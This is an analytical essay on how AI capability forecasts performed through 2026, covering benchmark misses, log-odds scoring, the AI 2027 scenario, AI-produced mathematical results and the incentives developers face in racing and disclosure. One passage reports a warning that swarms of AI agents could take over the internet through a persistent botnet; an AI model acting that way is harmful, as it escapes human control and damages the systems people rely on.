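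The later forecasts look much worse. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The median expert had given AI a one-in-four chance of exceeding 93% by 2030, and it did so more than four years early. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast 97% for 2030, which was more optimistic than most panelists' forecasts but still years too slow.

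In late 2025, panelists forecast AI scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

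This miss is less informative than it sounds, because the hard set had only 15 problems, each worth almost 7 points. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the top four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added two to the total that any model could do. That was a real improvement, but the five-year forecast came true after one model solved just four more problems than each of those earlier models, so it was probably a poor forecast on a coarse measure.

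The panel's forecasts in 2026 have followed a similar pattern. In April and May, experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October he thought it was on track.

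In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on this question, the reverse of the 2022 tournament.

Panelists also forecast AI's progress at forecasting. In February 2026, superforecasters expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions, by 2028. Experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between AI agents and skilled human forecasters, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. This result doesn't show that AI has beaten skilled forecasters, but even 2028 now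 looks too late.

Panelists have slightly raised their estimates of AI's importance. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This is a small revision given how many of their benchmark forecasts had already failed by then, unless they believe that benchmarks have little to do with AI's importance.

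### Why the two groups differed on FrontierMath

AI Digest's forecasters predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and LEAP's experts predicted 31%. The result was 40.7%. AI Digest's median was close because it combined one group that guessed too high with another that guessed too low, so its accuracy doesn't show that its forecasters were far better informed.

The forecasts differed depending on whether people made them before or after o3 raised the reported record from 2% to about 24% in December 2024. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30 points below the eventual result. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, AI Digest's check on the survey, notes that o3 had passed this group's forecast for the end of 2025 before the year began. The median forecast made after o3 was about 10 points too high. The combined median was almost exactly right.

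The better comparison is between LEAP's experts, who were about 10 points too low, and the AI Digest forecasters who knew about o3, who were about 10 points too high. Much of the remaining disagreement came from their starting points. The AI Digest forecasters started from the 24% that OpenAI had measured for o3, while LEAP's experts saw the 19% that Epoch AI had measured for a different model, o4-mini. (In Epoch AI's tests, o3's best score was also about 19%.) In August, while LEAP's results were being prepared, Google's Gemini 2.5 raised the record to 29%, so most of the increase that LEAP's experts expected by December had already happened.

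Forecasters' outlook on AI progress probably mattered too. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines sooner also gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath, and the survey attracted many such people. But optimism would not always have helped. In early 2025, 15 forecasters answering Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) gave a median forecast of 65.7%, which was 25 points too high.

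AI Digest's forecasters also had an easier task because they forecast only one year, whereas LEAP's worst errors were about 2027 and 2030. Nobody knows how well AI Digest's group would have done on those dates, although people who expect machines to outdo all human workers by 2030 would presumably have predicted very high scores.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Hardly any forecasters expected AI to solve a famous open problem as soon as it did. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. These are seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes, and humans had solved only one. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem.

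The exact year, 2054, depends partly on statistical choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that respondents in this series of surveys give a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and different ways of doing this give different medians. But these choices seem unlikely to explain an error of 28 years.

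LEAP's panelists did better eight months later, though not well. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 they gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most about benchmarks, gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

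Many panelists with low forecasts pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and that in the one earlier case the gap was more than seven years. A panelist who thought the question required an award could have given a very low probability for 2027 even if she expected a proof. Others said the models of 2025 could not produce the new concepts such problems need. OpenAI's solution came from a later model, so it doesn't test that claim directly.

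Experts disagreed about this more than about almost anything else. For 2040, a quarter of them put the probability of a solution above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. The median of 60% does not show that a substantial minority thought a solution very likely.

### How AI 2027 has held up

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantities they had predicted in AI 2027 were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised the figure to closer to 75%, using data up to July. AI 2027 is unusual in having overestimated the pace of progress, since most other forecasters in this period underestimated it.

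The percentage depends on how they combined the predictions. When they grouped predictions by category, the aggregates ranged from 58% to 66%. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They prefer the first method, which gives their own predictions the lower grade.

A single percentage can mislead, as a few items show. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that SWE-Bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of the timelines model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, because that curve contained an error.

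The oddest case is the estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, which has a multiplier of only 17%. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the team had since lowered its estimate of the early-2025 value. To see how such a revision affects the multiplier, suppose a scenario has some measure rising from 20 to 40 in a year, and researchers later find that it started at 10 and rose to 24. Measured from the scenario's starting point, it covered only 4 of the predicted 20 points, a multiplier of 20%. Yet it actually rose by 14 points, or 70% of the predicted increase. Most of the shortfall comes from the mistaken starting value rather than from the forecast of growth.

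Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but self-grading is more of a worry for these. In the scenario, coding agents take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and make substantial changes on their own. Lifland and Kokotajlo counted this as correct in spirit, though they acknowledged that people did not use agents in Slack especially often. A stricter judge might have graded the two parts of the prediction separately and marked one wrong.

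The *AI 2027 Tracker* is an outside check on the scenario's predictions, but it is only partly independent. Its creator is not affiliated with the scenario's authors, though the tracker uses the authors' own grading as one of its reference points. Each prediction has its own page with evidence for and against it. AI agents gather the evidence each week, and a human approves every change of status.

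It is also difficult to treat 65% or 75% as a measure of the authors' accuracy because, as Todd points out, the scenario described what they thought was the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median forecast. If someone thinks a project will most likely take two years but could easily take ten, their median estimate will be longer than two years, and they will expect the project to be more likely to finish after the two-year mark than before it.

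Todd nonetheless considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Citing the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he estimates that AI has progressed at 70–90% of the pace the scenario predicted. The scenario's revenue forecast was already too low by September 2026. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

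### Comparing the groups

Todd's article compares groups of forecasters over 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but somewhat less. He thinks only AI company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly.

The direction he describes is well supported, but his ranking of superforecasters below experts has weaker support. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts, and superforecasters have been more optimistic than experts about long software tasks. The clearest evidence for the ranking is the 2022 tournament, which had only four questions about AI's test performance.

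Todd also has an interest in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. But he is open about his own errors. Of five formal forecasts he reviewed, three were within his stated intervals and two were much too slow. He thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

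A bigger problem for any such comparison is that the misses are not independent. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks all reward skill at mathematics or programming, and models improved quickly at both once developers began training them to reason. A forecaster who underestimated that one change would have been too low on all three. If $n$ errors each have correlation $\rho$ with the others, they carry about as much information as

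$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. So a long list of benchmarks on which superforecasters were too low may amount to little more than one mistake, and people who got all ten right may have made one good guess.

This makes the forecasts that were wrong in the other direction valuable, including those for SWE-Bench Verified in 2025, FrontierMath (on Metaculus) and the public's concern about technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) notes that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, mostly held up, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but its predictions about politics and culture mostly did not. Skill at extending benchmark trends is little evidence of skill at predicting how people will respond to AI.

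Counting results early also biases the tally toward underestimates. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast of 75% by 2030 is proved too low as soon as a model scores much higher, but a forecast can't be proved too high until 2030. Anyone who tallied LEAP's long-term forecasts in 2026 would therefore have found underestimates and almost no overestimates, even if panelists had made equal numbers of both. The panel's FrontierMath forecasts were still wrong by a wide margin, but the overall share of underestimates will probably fall as the questions for 2027 and 2030 reach their deadlines.

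## Why do forecasts miss?

Progress sped up in 2024, so forecasters who gave weight to the older, slower trend guessed too low. But the speedup is much too small to explain why results forecast for 2030 arrived in 2026. Forecasters also misread percentage scores and assumed that certain tasks needed abilities that models lacked. Some forecasts were too high for related reasons, including misplaced trust in how quickly benchmark scores climb.

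### The trend changed in 2024

Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the record scores on its capabilities index from December 2021 to December 2025. The lines fit best if they meet in April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. Only 17 models set records in those four years, so the 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide (1.3 to 3.1), and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

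Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the upturn in scores, but the first of them came out in September 2024, five months after the upturn's estimated date. The method may account for the gap. It fits two lines that have to meet, so if scores jump suddenly, the fit can only follow the jump by turning upwards before it happens.

A later analysis supports this. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures by fitting each curve to earlier results and predicting later ones. On three measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused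 their reinforcement learning on that setting. So the acceleration may have been limited to the kinds of task that developers were training for.

Forecasters couldn't fit a separate trend line for reasoning models before any existed, and even in early 2025 there were very few models to fit it to. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* warned that recent trends might predict future performance better than pre-2024 trends. Todd recalls that it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends.

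Averaging the predictions of a fast trend and a slow one is sensible if both trends seem equally likely to hold, because it minimises the expected squared error. But if the fast trend continues, the average will be too low, and everyone who forecast this way will be wrong in the same direction.

The average of the two slopes is 11.9 points a year, so after two years the averaged forecast has risen by 23.8 points and the index by 31. At its faster rate, the index gains that difference in less than six months. A forecast that ignored the new trend completely would be about 11 months behind after two years.

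Errors of this size can't explain the worst misses. If progress went 1.85 times as fast as expected, a five-year forecast would take 2.7 years to come true. LEAP's median expert expected FrontierMath scores to reach 75% by the end of 2030, more than five years after the forecast, but scores passed that level in little over a year.

How a forecaster averages matters more for time horizons because they grow exponentially. After two years, a horizon that doubles every seven months is 11 times as long, and one that doubles every four months is 64 times as long. The midpoint is 26 times if the forecaster averages the growth rates, and 37 times if the forecaster averages the results.

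Cotra relied mostly on the old trend when she predicted a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026. METR (2026) later estimated that horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024 on its old tasks and every 89 days on its new ones. Even the slower rate implied about 45 hours by the end of the year, above her 80th percentile of 40. After one very strong result in February, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, though on new tasks, so her revised guess may well have been less accurate than her original forecast.

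### Percentages hide the size of a step

Todd names a second mistake, which was not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Since steady progress on an S-shaped curve multiplies the odds of success, the natural unit is the log-odds:

$$\ell(y) = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$$

| Rise in score | Odds before | Odds after | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
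| 2% to 4% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.111 | 0.250 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.111 | 0.136 | 0.20 |

Measured in log-odds, a model whose score rises from 2% to 4% has made about three and a half times as much progress as one that rises from 10% to 12%, though both gained two percentage points. The first model gained 0.71 in log-odds, and the same gain starting from 10% would bring a model to 18.5%.

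This mistake causes large errors when scores are very low or very high. Near the middle, the S-curve is almost straight, so the choice of unit hardly matters. On FrontierMath, for example, the record rose from about 19%, for models released in April 2025, to 40.7% at the end of that year. Extending that trend for nine months gives 65% in ordinary percentage points and 70% in log-odds. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%, so even the log-odds forecast would have been 24 points too low.

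The experts' FrontierMath forecasts also suggest some other cause. The experts expected progress to slow, presumably because they thought the remaining problems were much harder. Their predictions for 2025, 2027 and 2030 imply a rise of 12 percentage points a year until 2027 and about 7 a year after that. Measured in log-odds, the rise also slows, from 0.50 a year to 0.30.

SWE-Bench Verified shows how the same curve can lead to overestimates. The record was 71.7% when many people answered the AI Digest survey, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%. According to Epoch AI, some forecasters reasoned that scores climb quickly on the steep part of the S-curve, but the curve is steepest at 50% and has begun to flatten by 72%. At 88%, each step in log-odds adds fewer than half as many points as at 50%. To reach the forecast, the odds of success would have had to nearly triple. They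 rose by two-thirds, and the final score was 80.9%.

Forecasters were also optimistic because developers were optimising their models for this benchmark and reasoning models seemed well suited to it. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds the 81% result slightly puzzling. Between 5% and 10% of the questions are probably faulty, which is too few to hold scores down to 81%. The models Epoch AI has run have together solved 87% of the problems at least once, so a single model would have had to solve about as many as all of them combined to reach the forecast 88%. Epoch AI says the shortfall may have been chance, and one seven-point error is too little evidence to rule that out.

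### Did new mathematics need new ideas?

Many people expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new mathematics. Todd did too, and he says this is partly why his forecast for the Millennium Prize Problems was so low. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted important results. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

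In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On 6 October the company released papers on 372 more open problems. One showed that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, never have a real part above 7/8. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself.

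To measure how unusual this was, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and people had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, and the previous record for a whole year was four. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) gives djbinder's figures for the top 300. People and AI systems resolved 95 of these in 2026, and AI contributed to all but seven. At the earlier pace, the progress of those six months would have taken about 25 years.

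Most of AI's mathematical results were not counterexamples, although the Navier–Stokes result was one, a case in which smooth flow breaks down. This weakens the argument that the gap remains because AI has found only counterexamples, which might take more searching than insight. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results from October, or 21%. djbinder found a similar share among AI's solutions to the top 300 problems, and a slightly higher one, about a quarter, among human solutions of the past decade.

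Leech and colleagues found that the October release included 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important.

Forecasters who expected models to succeed far less often on open problems than on benchmarks were right. OpenAI's model produced results on 9% of the roughly 4,000 open problems it attempted, while the best FrontierMath score was 94%. But many of these forecasters seem to have missed how many attempts a developer can afford. Leech and colleagues report that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing time, which they put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost about the same, the whole effort cost at most a few million dollars.

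If a model solves each problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If models have an independent 0.1% chance of solving each of 4,000 important problems, they have a 98% chance of solving at least one. So a forecaster could have thought models were nearly hopeless at new mathematics and still expected them to solve an important problem. The argument is weaker for the Millennium Prize Problems, since only six were left. OpenAI also put far more effort into some results than others. It used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and the zeta-function proof did not come from its standard procedure.

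Forecasters may also have been wrong to assume that famous problems require new concepts. The LEAP panelists who doubted that the models of 2025 could produce such concepts may have been right about that. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta-function paper introduces a new sieve but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", though he still called the solutions deeply creative. If much of the work is noticing that a known technique applies somewhere unexpected, a system trained on most of the literature has an obvious advantage.

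Forecasters could already have calculated the effect of repeated attempts in 2025, but nobody could have known whether the Riemann hypothesis needed a radically new concept until someone had a proof.

### Old numbers and expected silence

A forecast that starts from an outdated figure will be wrong even if its growth rate is right. The median revenue forecast in the AI Digest survey was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than forecast, by a factor of almost five.

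Forecasters seem to have underestimated growth again a year later. Todd writes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

The median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high, and it would probably have been even further off if everyone had seen the up-to-date record score. The survey opened with a record of 55%, and the organisers took several weeks to update it to 71.7%. Some people cited the older figure when explaining their forecasts, which would have made those forecasts lower.

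Forecasters predicted a score of 62% on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, and the result was 82%. Many thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because a model that looked good at cyberattacks would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI found this reasoning in the few dozen written explanations it had, but it also found that some forecasters simply expected the tasks to be hard and did not extend the existing trend.

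Comparing the benchmarks in log-odds gives a rough test of whether Cybench was special:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Predicted rise in log-odds | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 1.06 | 0.51 |

Scores on Cybench and OSWorld improved by almost the same amount, but forecasters expected much less progress on Cybench. They may have lowered their Cybench forecast because they expected developers not to publish their results. If they had expected as large a rise as on OSWorld, they would have predicted about 71%, so lowering the forecast accounts for perhaps half of the error. The expectation that developers wouldn't publish may explain less than that, since a belief that hacking tasks are unusually hard would also have led to a lower forecast.

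Forecasters in the survey thought OpenAI was unlikely to give a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and some again expected the company to underreport. Epoch AI points out that a motive to underreport would have applied equally to cybersecurity and model autonomy, where most forecasters correctly expected higher ratings. It thinks forecasters mainly erred by underestimating how much models could help people with little training.

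Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by estimating separately what models will be able to do and how likely anyone is to publish it. Someone who is 80% sure that a model will reach a score, and 50% sure that its developer would report the score if the model did, should put the chance of a published result at 40%. If no result appears, the capability estimate could still be right.

### From test scores to effects

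The AI Digest group predicted about half the revenue that AI companies reached and about three times the actual level of public concern. If forecasters had simply underestimated AI, their errors about its effects should all have been in the same direction. Some of those who predicted that more than 5% of Americans would call technology the country's most important problem expected that AI would disrupt the job market or that fears about its safety would spread.

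The measure explains part of the error, because a person can worry a great deal about AI and still say that the cost of living is the country's most important problem. Epoch AI also suspects that many forecasters just picked a round number like 1% or 2%. Even a careful forecaster could not have predicted the result of an opinion poll from a FrontierMath score without some theory of how people react to AI.

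Forecasts can miss when they cover a narrow measure and leave out how people will respond to it. The essay *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* gives two examples. The writer had expected much worse Covid outbreaks in countries without lockdowns, but people there read about crowded hospitals and stayed at home anyway. The writer also failed to foresee how much ChatGPT would raise awareness of AI risk. The essay recommends checking a forecast for "incongruent" combinations, such as full hospitals and full restaurants at the same time.

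This is good advice, but forecasters can't use it to predict how strong the response will be. Anyone who had learned from the example of ChatGPT to expect a bigger public reaction would have done worse on the survey's question about concern.

Predictions of rapid economic change have often failed because forecasters overlooked the steps between AI gaining an ability and people using it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists a failed prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. A hospital that buys a program for reading scans still needs someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis and talk to other doctors. The site marks four of its five settled forecasts as misses, but it selects the loudest public predictions, so this is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

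Unlike Hinton, most forecasters in Todd's comparison expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. They could be right about this even though they underestimated AI revenue, because annualized revenue of $100 billion is enormous for two young companies but less than half a percent of the US economy.

Scenarios that extrapolate quickly from benchmarks to real work can also greatly overestimate progress. Naam compared AI 2027 with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the scenario's time horizons were more than 110 times as long as those he derived from either company's data, a gap of almost seven doublings. The definitions differ too much for the exact ratio to mean much, but this alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

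### Which errors were avoidable?

Forecasters could have avoided several of these errors with information they already had, by converting scores to log-odds and looking up the latest revenue figures. Some forecasters predicted average RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest that seemed possible given the task limits in the survey's notes. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both of his mistakes, averaging the trends and misreading the percentages, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

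Hindsight can make the error seem more avoidable than it was, because the evidence for the faster trend now looks obvious and the reasons for doubting it are hard to remember. In early 2025, a forecaster could have known that the trend might have changed, but not that the change would last. That uncertainty called for a wider interval than Cotra's, which was too narrow to include the faster trend.

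Trends can also change again after forecasters have adjusted to the last change. In November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

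Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the acceleration "very unexpected", though some of them had written AI 2027, which describes this kind of acceleration. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given AI only a 50% chance of replacing a leading company's human researchers before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027. Their revision relies heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and the broad capabilities indices show no matching break in early 2026.

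If both accelerations are real, the pace of progress has changed twice in about five years. At that rate, the chance of another change in any given year would be about a third ($1-e^{-0.4}$), although two events are a very small sample. The next change could be a slowdown. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, which would slow progress unless AI's own contribution to research compensated.

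## What do developers gain from acting on, sharing or withholding forecasts?

A capability forecast helps a developer decide how much to spend on its next model. Publishing the forecast can attract money, staff and political influence, but it can also help rivals or alarm regulators. Developers therefore have reasons to publicize some results and withhold others. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed figures that developers rarely share, and either commercial or safety motives could explain why.

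### Paying for a model with unknown abilities

Ganguli and colleagues describe economic, scientific and prestige motives for building large models. The economic motive depends most on forecasts, because scaling laws let a developer estimate a model's cost and general quality. If a valuable use improves smoothly as the loss falls, the developer can also estimate the return, which is rare in speculative research. In a small demonstration, the group found that larger language models worked better as recommendation systems, with hardly any training data for the task.

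The developer doesn't need to know which uses will work. Suppose it has ideas for 100 products, each with a 30% chance of success and each worth $20 million if it succeeds. The expected total is $600 million, and if the products succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation is only about $90 million. But products built on the same model tend to fail together, for example when a rival releases a cheaper model. With a correlation of just 0.2 between products, the standard deviation rises to about $420 million. A scaling law reduces the risk that the model will be poor but leaves most of the market risk in place.

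Developers also have scientific reasons to build large models. Researchers need access to a large model to study one, and they can judge a new algorithm by how much it improves the scaling law. A large model also brings prestige to the institution that built it, which helps with recruiting and selling unrelated services, and sometimes adds to national pride. Ganguli and colleagues conclude that developers have strong incentives to build, disclose and even deploy models without knowing everything the models can do.

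Their evidence is a timeline of announcements. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in Israel, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States began announcing models of similar size. This is good evidence that many companies wanted such models, but weaker evidence that they wanted to announce them, because a company that trained one without announcing it would not appear on the timeline.

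### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

These motives apply to a single company with no competitors. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman added competitors in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of a race to build a transformative AI system. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises its assumptions. Each team has a capability $c_i$ between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, which determines how fast it could go without precautions. It chooses a safety level $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and since precautions slow it down, its score is

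$$\text{score}_i = c_i - s_i$$

The team with the highest score wins, and the winning team's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ measures how much the team minds losing.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the rival can win by cutting its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$. That victory is worth about $s-\Delta$ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The rival holds back only if the second amount is at least as large, so the safest level at which the leader can still win is

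$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

With $e = 1$ and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose 0.5, the rival could win by choosing a level just below 0.2.

Teams may also know less than this. For two teams whose capabilities are evenly spread between 0 and $\mu$, solving the model gives these average chances of disaster:

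| | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu = 2$, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $\mu = 0.5$, $e = 0.5$ | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both cases, safety is highest when teams don't know their positions in the race. A team without that knowledge gives up safety for an uncertain improvement in its chance of winning. A team that knows it is slightly behind could win by cutting safety a little, so the leader has to cut its own safety in response. A large lead allows more caution, but safety cannot rise above 1, so the extra caution when leads are very large doesn't fully offset the safety lost in close races.

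Telling a team its rival's position can make the race safer, as in the second row, because a team that knows only its own capability has to guard against a close rival even when it is far ahead.

A developer that publishes a credible forecast or a loss curve may therefore give a close rival a reason to cut corners on safety. But the model can't be used to decide whether the developer should publish, because its teams choose their safety level once and have no way to agree on a limit. OpenAI published its losses mainly for the sake of such an agreement.

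Many people expect the size of a possible catastrophe to restrain the racers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds conditions under which it doesn't, however large the catastrophe is. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the first system causes a catastrophe of cost $D$ with probability $p$, no matter who deploys it. If winning is otherwise worth $W$ and losing is worth $L$, the gain from winning is

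$$(W - pD) - (L - pD) = W - L$$

The catastrophe cancels out because the loser suffers it too.

This calculation assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, at the same risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this reasoning, arguing that racing makes rivals more likely to race and that advocates of racing may overestimate the prize. If holding back makes the rival slower or more careful, the two $pD$ terms are no longer equal, and the risk of catastrophe affects the developer's choice again. A developer's beliefs about its rivals' next models can then matter as much as its knowledge of its own, and an exaggerated forecast from one company could speed up the others.

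### Reasons to boast and reasons to keep quiet

A developer that publishes a strong result or forecast reaches several audiences at once, and most of them could react in more than one way:

| Audience | Possible gain | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Money for the next training run | Disappointment if the model falls short |
| Job applicants | Researchers who want to work on the best models | Some people stay away from work they consider reckless |
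| Customers | Sales and longer contracts | Some wait for the next model |
| Governments | Influence over policy | Closer scrutiny or restrictions |
| Rivals | Some may give up competing | Others learn what is achievable and work faster |
| Courts | Little | Evidence that the company foresaw a harm |
| Criminals | None | Interest in misusing the model |

A developer can respond to these pressures by choosing what to emphasise, without saying anything false. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* accuses AI companies of promoting the new abilities of reasoning models while playing down how little pretraining had grown since GPT-4. Investors who heard only about the new abilities could reasonably have thought pretraining was still working as before.

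Warnings can also serve a company's interests. A company that predicts its industry's products will soon be dangerous also implies that they are powerful. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow progress at the frontier. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) argues that existential risk serves as marketing for Anthropic and that the call to slow down "functions like a moat" because it would keep new competitors out.

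In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a commercial benefit from responsible conduct. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media, he says, sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and concedes that it works best for the leading company, which also accelerates the field by being ahead.

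Trent and Amodei agree that a company benefits from a reputation for caution. Trent sees this benefit as a reason for suspicion, while Amodei sees a way to improve the industry. The benefit is weak evidence about whether a warning is accurate, since a company would gain in the same way from a true warning as from a false one.

### What outsiders can infer from silence

In 1981, the economists Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of a well-known argument that companies with good products soon have to disclose how good they are, which forces nearly all other companies to disclose too. The example below applies the argument to AI, which neither of them was writing about.

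Suppose developers' scores on some test are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it or stay silent. It cannot lie, because outsiders can check any published score. Every developer wants outsiders to think well of its model, and outsiders know all of this.

If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would guess a score of 50 for each. Developers with scores above 50 would gain by publishing. The silent ones would then have scores between 0 and 50, so outsiders would guess 25, and those above 25 would publish too. This repeats until every developer with a score above zero has a reason to publish.

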